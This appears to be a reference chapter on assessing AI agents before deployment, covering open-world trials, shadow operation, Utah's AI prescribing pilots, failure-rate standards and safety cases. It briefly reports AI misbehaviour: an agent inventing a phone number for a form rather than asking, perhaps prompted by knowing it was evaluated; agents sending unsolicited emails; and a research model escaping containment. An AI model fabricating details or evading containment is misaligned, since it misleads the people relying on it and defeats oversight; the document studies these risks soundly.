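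The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. People had to step in five times. The researchers attributed four of these interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one to the agent, which forgot where to find its login details.

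The agent's records show that it made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which a pass-or-fail test would have missed. The finished app also has a sound switch that does nothing. Apple approved the app anyway, so its approval was a poor measure of quality.

Benchmarks leave out much of this because their designers have to specify each task precisely enough for a computer to grade it. Open-world evaluations can include more of it, but other researchers can't easily repeat them or use them to rank agents, and judging the results takes experts a lot of time.

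The small number of attempts is the biggest drawback for forecasting. One success in one attempt is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. The trials are also meant to measure the most an agent can do, so people help it. An assessor who wants to know how the agent will do unattended should count every intervention as a failure, including the four that the researchers excused, because a crash or a login rule would also stop an unattended agent.

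A trial can also change the agent's behavior. The researchers told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They think this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number.

These trials can also cause harm. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The paper recommends having a second agent watch for trouble as it happens, since people may not read the records until it's too late.

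Open-world evaluations are better at finding new kinds of situation than at measuring a failure rate. After its agent had run an office shop for a month, Anthropic knew to test it on customers who haggle for fun. Anthropic would need a larger sample to find out how often such customers appear.

### Shadow operation

In *shadow operation*, the system receives live cases and records what it would do, while the existing staff or software continues to do the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after simulator tests and before a limited release. Shadow operation is possible even if no AI has been deployed before, as long as staff or software already does the job. The furniture shop's agent could propose a decision on every incoming email for a month while staff replied as usual, and the shop could then compare the agent's proposals with the staff's replies.

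Live cases can reveal faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for embodied agents, such as robots, first in isolation and then in shadow operation alongside a running system. The isolated tests never detected unstable retrying, which depended on live timing. The isolated tests found an average of 24 cases per run in which an update had drifted from the system's policies, and shadow operation found 17 more. Shadow operation found no additional updates that made the system worse at recovering from errors, because the isolated tests had already caught them all.

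*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automatic checker that looks for signs of fabricated content in an AI agent's output. In offline tests, it raised no false alarms on four sound examples. On its first day in shadow operation, it flagged a star-rating field that legitimately repeated across about ten sources. The error would have caused a false alarm every day, but the developers fixed it within hours. The checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. By the rule of three, it could still raise a false alarm on as many as one day in nine, and the lack of alarms doesn't show that it would catch a real fabrication.

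Shadow operation can't show the effects of a system's actions, because the system doesn't take any. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example from a rental assistance program. In September 2022, a model listed 100 people as likely to become homeless within a year, while the program kept choosing recipients as usual. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the 20% that earlier tests had suggested. Seventeen of them had neither asked for rental assistance nor received it.

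The forecast was accurate, and the model had found people the program was missing. But nobody could tell whether rental assistance would have kept those 17 people housed, so the researchers planned a randomized trial.

The furniture shop has the same problem with every exchange that runs to more than one email. If staff grant a refund that the agent would have refused, the customer's next email thanks them, and the shop never sees the angry reply that the agent would have had to deal with. The agent drafts each reply from a conversation in which staff wrote all the earlier ones. It may do worse after a mistake of its own, and shadow operation can't measure how much worse. Customers also can't learn to exploit an agent whose answers they never see, so a month without incidents gives no information about h.

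*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow operation for high-risk uses of language models. Where a model's output directly influences what people do, the paper recommends a limited release with stopping rules set in advance.

### Nolla Health's staged release in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and must refer severe cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and forbids Nolla from using its terms of service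 to avoid liability for harm.

*Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) reports that oversight loosens in three stages. We calculated the last column ourselves by applying the rule of three to the error rate at the end of each stage.

| Patients | Review by physicians | Bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
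| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Depends on the size of the sample |

The rule's assumptions may not hold here because people who sign up in the first month may be keener on technology or have simpler skin problems than those who come later.

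Nolla doesn't need a perfect record to move on. It needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but the upper bound on the rate of disagreement would then be about 10%, not 3%. A system that physicians would disagree with 10% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing. One that they would disagree with exactly 5% of the time has about a 38% chance of failing. (These are also this reference's own calculations.)

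The requirement of no serious adverse events can easily miss rare harms. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 500. For the first 100 patients, the absence of harm is also partly due to the physicians, who can block a bad prescription before anyone uses it. These gaps are easier to accept in a domain limited to acne creams than they would be for heart drugs.

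#### What counts as agreement

An earlier Utah pilot shows how test results can differ from results in use. In the pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. *Prescription Refills by AI?* reports that before launch, the system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. A state spokesperson also cited a figure above 99% in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the pilot's first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

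The rate of disagreement rose from 0.8% to 9%, but the tasks were different. The first figure comes from choosing treatments in urgent care, and the second from renewing prescriptions, which involves decisions such as whether a patient should stay on a blood-pressure drug. Comparing the test cases with the planned use could have shown before launch that the 99.2% agreement rate didn't predict the rate for renewals.

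Physicians also disagree with one another. When a reviewer asked for more information instead of approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case and usually found the extra information unnecessary. At least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The two physicians therefore differed on about 6% of all renewals, more than the 5% disagreement Nolla's target allows. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% target if only the first reviewer's approval counted and pass if either physician's did. A regulator should decide whose approval counts before the results come in, especially if the reviewers work for the company, as Doctronic's did. A third pilot, by Legion Health, requires more than 98% agreement on its first 250 psychiatric renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Human reviewers might not agree with one another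 that often.

#### When the count should start again

Doctronic's physicians thought the system had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them on clinical grounds, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. After such a change, the 91% figure would apply only to the old version. The new version may approve some renewals that the old one rightly refused, so at least the renewals that only the new version approves need a fresh review.

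The number of reviewed cases also has to match the variety of the work. Doctronic's list contains 191 drugs. *Prescription Refills by AI?* says that physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the requirement as the first 250 patients. If the second description is right, physicians might see little more than one prescription per drug, and some drugs would probably go unreviewed. As Bishop and Povyakalo's formula shows, the bound then depends on the common kind of case with the fewest tests. Nolla's 100 patients are fewer, but they cover a single condition and a short list of treatments.

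The same applies when a company widens the domain, as Waymo did when it expanded its driverless taxis to freeways. If Nolla added severe acne after 500 clean cases, those cases would provide no bound for the new patients, and physicians would have to go back to approving each prescription.

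## Setting the tolerable failure rate from the stakes

Nolla's 5% limit on disagreement with physicians may suit acne creams, but a system that can do more harm needs a lower limit. Safety engineers have standard methods for deciding how much lower, and all of them start by grading how severe the harm could be.

### From severity to a permitted rate

The US Department of Defense uses a risk matrix set out in *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). Engineers grade how much harm an accident could do and how likely the accident is, then look up the risk level in the matrix.

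| Likelihood | Catastrophic: a death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, or $1 million or more | Marginal: lost work days, or $100,000 or more | Negligible: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
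| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means a chance of less than one in a million. A program that accepts nothing above Medium risk therefore has to keep the chance of a fatal accident below that figure, but it can tolerate occasional injuries that make someone miss a day of work.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults, grades faults by *severity* (how badly people could be hurt), *exposure* (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous), and *controllability* (whether the driver or someone else could still avoid the harm). A table turns the three grades into a level from A to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

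A comparison of safety standards for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, shows how much depends on the last two grades. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, may fail to slow down on a tightly curved exit ramp because of the limits of its radar. The car could then hit the one in front. That hazard has the highest severity, but drivers are seldom on such ramps with the system engaged, and the standard's examples suggest that they can easily take over. The result is QM, so a potentially fatal crash no longer counts as a safety problem. (ISO 26262 uses the worst situation for each hazard, so the final level might be higher.)

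NHTSA found it unclear what evidence supported the controllability grade, and noted that people are bad at estimating the chance of rare events. It considers relying on severity alone the most conservative approach when valid figures are missing. For an AI agent, controllability often depends on how carefully a person reviews its actions.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets a numerical failure band for each of its four integrity levels. The first set of bands in the table, from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), is for devices that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown. The second set, from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, is for systems that work continuously.

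| Level | Permitted failures per demand | Permitted dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The same reasoning applies to the furniture shop's most serious risk, which is that its agent gives a customer's home address to someone who means them harm. All the numbers here are invented.

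1. The shop decides that it can accept serious harm from a disclosure at most once in 100 years.
2. It estimates that one disclosure in 50 leads to serious harm. It can therefore accept one disclosure every two years.
3. It receives 50,000 emails a year, and one in 50 gives the agent an opportunity to reveal an address. That makes 2,000 opportunities in two years.
4. The tolerable failure rate is therefore one in 2,000 such emails, which falls in the band for level 3.

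By the rule of three, the shop would need about 6,000 tests on emails of this kind, all without a failure, to support that rate. The second step is the weakest, because the shop has probably never measured how often a disclosure leads to harm. If the true figure were one in five, the limit would be one in 20,000, which falls in the level 4 band. A stalker is also deliberately trying to cause a disclosure, so the shop has to compare the limit with the agent's failure rates both under attack and on ordinary emails.

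Following the practices that IEC 61508 recommends for an integrity level doesn't prove that a system fails as rarely as the level requires. In their review *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what following those practices allows anyone to claim.

The military standard doesn't use failure rates for software, because they can't be estimated from past data. It grades software by how severe an accident it could cause and how much control it has. If software acts with no chance for anyone to intervene and could cause a Catastrophic or Critical accident, engineers have to analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they skip any of this, the standard rates the software's contribution to risk as High.

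Much of that work reveals little about a neural network because, as Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also argues that setting a tolerable risk for such models is hard because they fail in new ways, and nobody has been able to quantify these failures as engineers do for control systems.

### What raises the stakes for software agents

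Four features of a deployment matter most for an agent that acts through software:

- **Irreversible actions.** *MIL-STD-882E* grades significant environmental damage as Critical if someone can reverse it and Catastrophic if nobody can. Similarly, a leaked address is worse than a mistaken refund, which the shop may be able to recover.
- **Wide permissions.** An agent can do only as much direct damage as its credentials allow. The standard prefers removing a hazard by design to relying on procedures and training, and it doesn't let anyone classify a hazard as eliminated because of a warning.
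- **Scale.** One fault can repeat in every copy of an agent. Khlaaf's severity scale for general AI models takes account of this, and rates a consequential error as Critical if it affects many people but lower if it affects only a few.
- **Slow discovery.** If the agent mishandles 1% of 50,000 emails a year in the same way, a shop that notices within a week has about ten mistakes to correct. One that notices after a year has 500.

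Scale also explains some limits that seem extreme. Civil aircraft regulations allow a critical system less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They consider the limit reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

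### Measuring stakes in actual use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's programming interface. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 on both risk, where 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and autonomy, meaning how far the agent acted without explicit human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

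| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Anthropic describes the vast majority of actions as low-risk, and few groups scored high on both scales. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. About 80% of all actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

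These figures are less reassuring about a particular deployment than about the average action. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so the furniture shop's agent would take an irreversible action in almost every job. Even for a typical agent, with a rate of 0.8% per action, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action if they occurred independently. The sample also gives extra weight to work that takes many steps, and nearly half of it was software engineering.

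The scores are rough. Claude had no fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic says the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Staff couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, though they checked the method against internal data where possible. Claude often classified actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share with human involvement is probably below 73%. It also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

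Averaging hides rare dangers too. If 99% of a group's actions score 1 and the rest score 10, the group averages 1.09. Anthropic also left out groups with too few actions or customers, which could exclude an unusual but dangerous use.

The method is the most useful part for an assessor, who could use it to score the actions an agent takes in a rehearsal. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a way to score autonomy without running the agent, by inspecting the code that connects the model to its tools. That score would be available before any rehearsal, but autonomy is only one part of the stakes, since a fully autonomous agent that sorts holiday photographs can't do much harm.

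### Whether stakes predict failure

Stakes depend on what happens after a mistake, so there is no direct reason to expect them to predict how often a system makes one. If the furniture shop raised its refund ceiling from $50 to $5,000 without telling the agent or its customers, the agent would receive the same emails and misread the same ones, but each error could cost a hundred times as much.

This argument is convincing for the insect classifier, which has no information about the consequences of a wrong answer. It is weaker for a language-model agent, which can often tell what is at stake and may act more cautiously. Anthropic found that when its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped by itself, 11% of the time it was to get approval or confirmation before acting. But the study relates these stops to task complexity, not stakes, so it doesn't show that higher stakes make the agent more careful.

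High stakes could also raise the failure rate by attracting attackers, though the evidence is indirect. Almost 2,000 people took part in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, which offered prizes. This suggests that rewards attract attackers, but there was no similar competition without prizes to compare it with. Attackers also care about their own gain, which can differ greatly from the harm they cause. A wrong dose of a heart drug could kill a patient, yet hardly anyone would profit from it. Anthropic's staff tricked the AI running their office shop when very little was at stake. An assessor will learn more about the risk of attack by asking what an attacker could gain than by judging how severe a failure would be.

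Supervision might work in the opposite direction if people watch more closely when mistakes would do more harm. Some of Anthropic's figures fit this idea, since agents that handled chemicals or medical records had low autonomy scores, around 3. But the groups that dealt with stolen keys and cryptocurrency had a lot of autonomy. Although few actions had both high risk and high autonomy, this is weak evidence for the idea because high-risk actions were rare at every level of autonomy.

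People don't always supervise difficult work more closely. They were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching to some extent.

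These figures also do not show that supervision prevents failures. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could easily explain both changes.

High stakes also lead developers to follow stricter engineering practices, but Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence in their 2011 review that these practices reduce failures. The safest course is to use stakes only to set the tolerable failure rate, and to estimate the effects of attackers and supervisors separately.

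### When no practical amount of testing is enough

As the tolerable rate falls, it eventually becomes impossible to show by testing that a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini demonstrated this in 1993 with a simple model. Suppose a program runs for t₀ hours without failing, its failures would occur at a constant average rate, and the assessor started with no opinion about that rate. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

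t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must already have run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

An assessor can reach the same conclusion with less testing only if they were already confident in the system before testing it. In one example, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the testers can run it for only a thousand. They would essentially have to believe that the program met the requirement before they began.

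A developer's good record adds limited confidence that the next project will succeed. For someone with no prior opinion, the expected chance of success after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes still leave a one in twelve chance of failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed test records from a military-style command and control system whose engineers corrected each fault they found. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The common faults had appeared first, leaving the rarer ones. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

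Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 2011 that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. A million simulated copies could complete a billion hours of testing in six weeks. The main doubts are then whether the simulator resembles reality and whether the program that marks the results does so correctly. Both doubts are serious for a language-model agent, since a simulated customer does only what its designers, or another model, came up with.

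The standards don't resolve the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 but also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

Expert judgment can fill part of the gap. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect it to remain necessary because safety claims are rarely certain. But even a little doubt about a claim can make the possible failure rate much higher than the claimed one. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 cases, but can't say how often it fails if that is wrong. In the worst case, it would then always fail, so the overall chance of failure could be about 1%.

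An environment can therefore be too open-ended for the available evidence even if the system would do well there. If one agent fails once in a million cases and another fails once in a thousand, the first will almost certainly pass 300 tests, but the second has a 74% chance of passing them too. If the tolerable rate is one in 100,000, the first agent is safe enough and the second fails a hundred times too often. An assessor who has only seen an agent pass those 300 tests can't tell which of the two it is.

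Littlewood and Strigini describe three honest responses: deploy the system and admit that confidence is limited, don't deploy it, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard the last as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers shouldn't disguise by stretching the evidence. The shop could also reduce the stakes until its tests are sufficient, for instance by removing address lookup.

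### Rare disasters and people who never agreed to the risk

All these methods weigh the probability of harm against its size, and some people object that multiplying the two can mislead. Suppose one agent loses $50 on one email in 100, while another loses $500,000 on one in a million. Each costs an average of 50 cents per email. The shop can absorb regular $50 losses, but a $500,000 loss could bankrupt it. In a test of 10,000 emails, the first agent would make about 100 mistakes, while the second would have a 99% chance of making none. When losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous ones make up much of the total, the average of past losses will usually underestimate the true average.

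A matrix deals with part of this problem. *MIL-STD-882E* rates every Catastrophic hazard at least Medium, however unlikely it is, unless engineers have eliminated it. But its top severity category starts at one death or $10 million in losses, so an accident that kills a thousand people gets the same severity rating as one that kills a single person. An assessor who expects heavy-tailed losses needs more categories above the top one, or a hard cap on the largest possible loss.

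The average also ignores who bears the harm. The furniture shop saves money by using an agent, while the customer whose address leaks gains little and never agreed to the risk. IEC (2022) defines tolerable risk by what people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Under that definition, a company isn't entitled to set the limit from its own costs and benefits. The military standard requires a representative of the users to formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, but a shop's customers have no such representative.

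The objection doesn't rule out using averages for small, frequent losses that the shop can repay, such as mistaken refunds. It is much stronger for irreversible harms. For those, the shop should set a separate limit for the people at risk and not offset their harm against savings elsewhere.

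## Making the case and deciding

Comparing F with the tolerable failure rate is simple, but both numbers depend on assumptions that may be wrong. One is that next month's requests will resemble last month's, and another is that real attackers won't be much more cunning than the testers were. A safety case presents the estimates and assumptions as one argument so that other people can look for weak points before release.

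### The parts of a safety case

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump. The *top claim* is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins attaches *context* that specifies which pump is meant, which uses count as routine, and that "adequately safe" means the maker has reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Three *sub-claims* support the top claim, one each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Engineers then split each sub-claim into narrower ones until *evidence*, such as a test report, can support them directly.

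A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might be false even if the evidence for it is accurate. A laboratory test may correctly show that an insulin pump delivers the dose on its screen, but patients could still get too much insulin if they misread the screen. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s account of argument underlies most safety cases, called such exceptions "rebuttals".

UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles that Philip Koopman helped write, requires the developer to argue, in a safety case, that its own evidence is sufficient. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or a number of test miles, but it gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the argument must address.

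*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), is specific to machine learning. It divides the work into six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and each stage contributes a piece of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence from the process.

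Part of making the case is turning a safety requirement into something a model can meet. For example, a car might have to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 meters away. If its neural network draws boxes around people, engineers could require every box to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

The top claim in AMLAS is that the component meets its safety requirements in the *defined* environment. The description of that environment and the acceptable level of risk both come from outside the process. A developer could therefore follow AMLAS perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the description left something out. AMLAS also deals mainly with models that learn once from labeled examples, so it has to be adapted somewhat for a language-model agent.

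York's companion guidance, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole system and its surroundings. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method for "complex but known design domains". An environment can be complex and still known, like a busy railway junction. If the environment is open, the assessor also has to argue that the description of it misses very little, using the openness measures as evidence.

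### The case for a refund agent

Everything in this example is invented. An online retailer, much larger than the furniture shop, wants to release an agent that will handle 10,000 refund cases a week. The retailer can tolerate failures in up to 1% of cases.

| Kind of case | Cases a week | Failure rate | Failures | Cost of each | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (97.9%) | 9,790 | 0.8% | 78 | $20 | $1,566 |
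| Novel (2%) | 200 | 25% | 50 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Hostile (0.1%) | 10 | 10% | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.29% | 129 | | $7,566 |

F is 1.29%, so the agent fails too often. Novel cases are one in fifty but cause nearly two-fifths of the failures. The single hostile failure makes up about two-thirds of the loss.

The top claim of the safety case would be that the agent, with its current tools and permissions, will fail in no more than 1% of this retailer's refund cases over the next three months. The context has to define what counts as a refund case and what counts as a failure. The table shows where each measure is used in the safety case.

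| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The operational design domain (ODD) matches the deployment | A comparison with a month of real requests | The retailer starts selling in another country |
| 0.8% of familiar cases fail | Test results, weighted by the operational profile | The staff who marked the tests accepted replies that customers would dispute |
| At most 2% of cases are novel | A Good–Turing estimate from the same month | That month had no Christmas returns |
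| 25% of novel cases fail | Staff checks of the agent's replies to one-off requests | Developers had already used those requests to adjust the agent |
| 0.1% of cases are hostile, and 10% of those succeed | Attacks by testers who could adapt | Someone publishes a trick that works |
| A 1% failure rate is tolerable | The cost of past mistakes | A failure reveals a customer's address, which no refund can put right |

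The failure rate on familiar cases is the closest of these to a plain measurement. The two figures for novel cases also come from data, but they depend on how the assessor sorted the requests. The hostile share and the completeness of the ODD are judgments.

The 1% limit is a judgment about values as well as facts. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking such limits from an existing system, from standards or from people who know the setting. The retailer could start with how often its own staff get refunds wrong.

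Hawkins also recommends keeping claims about the system separate from claims about the evidence. For example, the claim that 25% of novel cases fail is about the agent, while the claim that competent staff checked the replies is about the evidence for that figure. Mixing the two tends to produce a long, rambling document in which readers lose track of the risks.

### Two remedies

The retailer could send novel cases to staff. If a filter catches 70% of them, staff handle 140 cases and the agent keeps 60 and gets 15 of those wrong. Total failures fall from 129 to 94, and F falls to 0.94%, which is within the limit.

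It could also cap refunds at $500. The hostile failure then costs $500 instead of $5,000, and the weekly loss falls from $7,566 to $3,066. But the agent still makes 129 mistakes, so F stays at 1.29% and the top claim is still false.

With both remedies, the agent meets the 1% limit and loses about $2,370 a week, plus the cost of staff time. That cost could be considerable, because if the filter also catches 5% of familiar cases by mistake, staff will have to handle 630 cases a week instead of 140.

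### When the decision flips

With F at 0.94%, six more failures a week would raise it above 1%. The table shows how much each input can change, with the others held fixed, before F exceeds 1%.

| Input | Estimate | Limit without the filter | Limit with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on familiar cases | 0.8% | 0.50% | 0.86% |
| Novelty rate | 2% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| Failure rate on novel cases | 25% | 10% | 34% |
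| Share of novel cases the filter catches | 70% | – | At least 59% |
| Staff error rate on those cases | 0% | – | 4% |
| Hostile share | 0.1% | None low enough | 0.7% |
| Failure rate under attack | 10% | None low enough | 66% |

Assuming that staff make no errors is optimistic, since novel cases are probably hard for people too. If staff get 5% of them wrong, F rises above 1% again. Whether staff mistakes should count depends on the wording of the top claim, which is another reason to settle that wording early. Inputs can also change together. A novelty rate of 2.5% or a 30% failure rate on novel cases would be acceptable alone, but with both, F is 1.01%.

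The familiar cases leave the least room for error. Suppose the 0.8% came from 80 failures in 10,000 tests. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.64% to 0.99%, which includes the limit of 0.86%. At the same observed rate, the retailer would need about 90,000 tests to get the whole interval below the limit.

Improving the filter would help more than running most of those tests. If it caught 90% of novel cases instead of 70%, the limit for familiar cases would rise to 0.96%, and about 12,000 tests would be enough. Estimating the failure rate on novel cases also takes much less checking. If staff check one week's 200 novel cases and find 50 mistakes, the interval is about 19% to 32%, which is below 34%.

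The hostile inputs hardly affect whether F passes. With the filter in place, attackers could succeed 66% of the time and F would still be within the limit. Someone who looked only at F might conclude that attacks don't matter, even though they cause most of the loss.

### Choosing a response

Besides releasing the agent or holding it back, the retailer can narrow the domain, restrict what the agent may do, add supervision or gather more evidence. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar range of options for the company's safety advisers, from approving a release to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections.

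Deploying the agent as it stands makes sense if the upper end of the estimate for F is below the limit, or if waiting would do more harm than the agent. If the retailer's staff get 2% of refunds wrong, an agent that gets 1.29% wrong would be an improvement. In that case the 1% limit was probably too strict, and the managers should change it openly before release instead of making an exception for one agent.

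Narrowing the domain works well when the novel cases are concentrated in one part of it. Suppose goods from outside sellers account for 5% of requests but three-quarters of the novel ones. Excluding requests about these goods would bring F down to 0.94% for the remaining cases, the same as the filter achieved. The exclusion is also more dependable than the filter, because the order record shows who sold an item, whereas the filter has to estimate whether a request is new. But staff would have to handle 500 requests a week, including 350 that the agent could probably have managed.

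Restricting the system's actions is the best choice when people can identify the worst outcome but can't estimate the chance of failure. The $500 cap, like the furniture shop's ceiling, should be combined with a limit on total refunds per day. If someone finds a trick that works and uses it 60 times in a week, the cap alone reduces the loss from $300,000 to $30,000, which is still a lot.

Supervision suits cases that people handle better than the agent and that someone can identify in time. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers who rely on people as a safeguard to account for human weaknesses, including a tendency to trust machines too readily. The filter avoids some of that problem because staff write the replies themselves. If they only reviewed the agent's drafts, they might approve many of the 25% that are wrong.

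More evidence is worth the delay only if it could change the decision. A week spent checking novel cases could change it, but another 10,000 tests on familiar cases probably wouldn't, because the interval would still include the limit.

Refusing to deploy a system is right when some failure can't be undone and no practical test or restriction can limit it. An agent that must be able to change customers' bank details might be such a case. Developers do sometimes stop a release. OpenAI, for example, halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns, which the Science Media Centre covered in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Refusal also disadvantages customers who would have had a faster answer, and this seldom appears in a safety case.

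### When a single openness score misleads

Managers who have to compare many deployments may want one number for how open each environment is. Suppose an assessor gives each of two environments several ratings from 0 (no concern) to 10 (no bound at all) and averages the ratings for each environment.

| | Internal tool | Public refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the ODD | 4 | 2 |
| Novelty | 4 | 1 |
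| Adversarial exposure | 4 | 10 |
| Stakes | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

The internal tool and the refund desk have the same average, but only the internal tool is ready for a decision. At the refund desk, nobody can say how often attackers will try or how often they will succeed, and the low novelty rating doesn't limit either. Averaging lets a good result on one measure offset a bad one on another, which makes sense for two costs in dollars but not when one of the risks has no known upper limit.

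F has a milder version of the same fault. If the retailer's agent, with its filter, received 70 hostile cases a week instead of 10, F would still be just under 1%, but the weekly loss from attacks would rise from $5,000 to $35,000.

The decision to deploy can depend on several separate checks instead of a single score, even though the final answer is a simple yes or no. The retailer could require F to be below 1%, the largest possible weekly loss to be below a set sum, and the chance of an irreversible harm to be below its own limit. If any of these measures had no bound, it would fail its check. A single score is enough for narrower purposes, such as comparing two versions of an agent in the same environment with the same permissions and attackers.

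### Safety cases at frontier laboratories

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since put safety cases into their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

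OpenAI moved in the same direction after one of its research models escaped containment in July 2026. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behavior.

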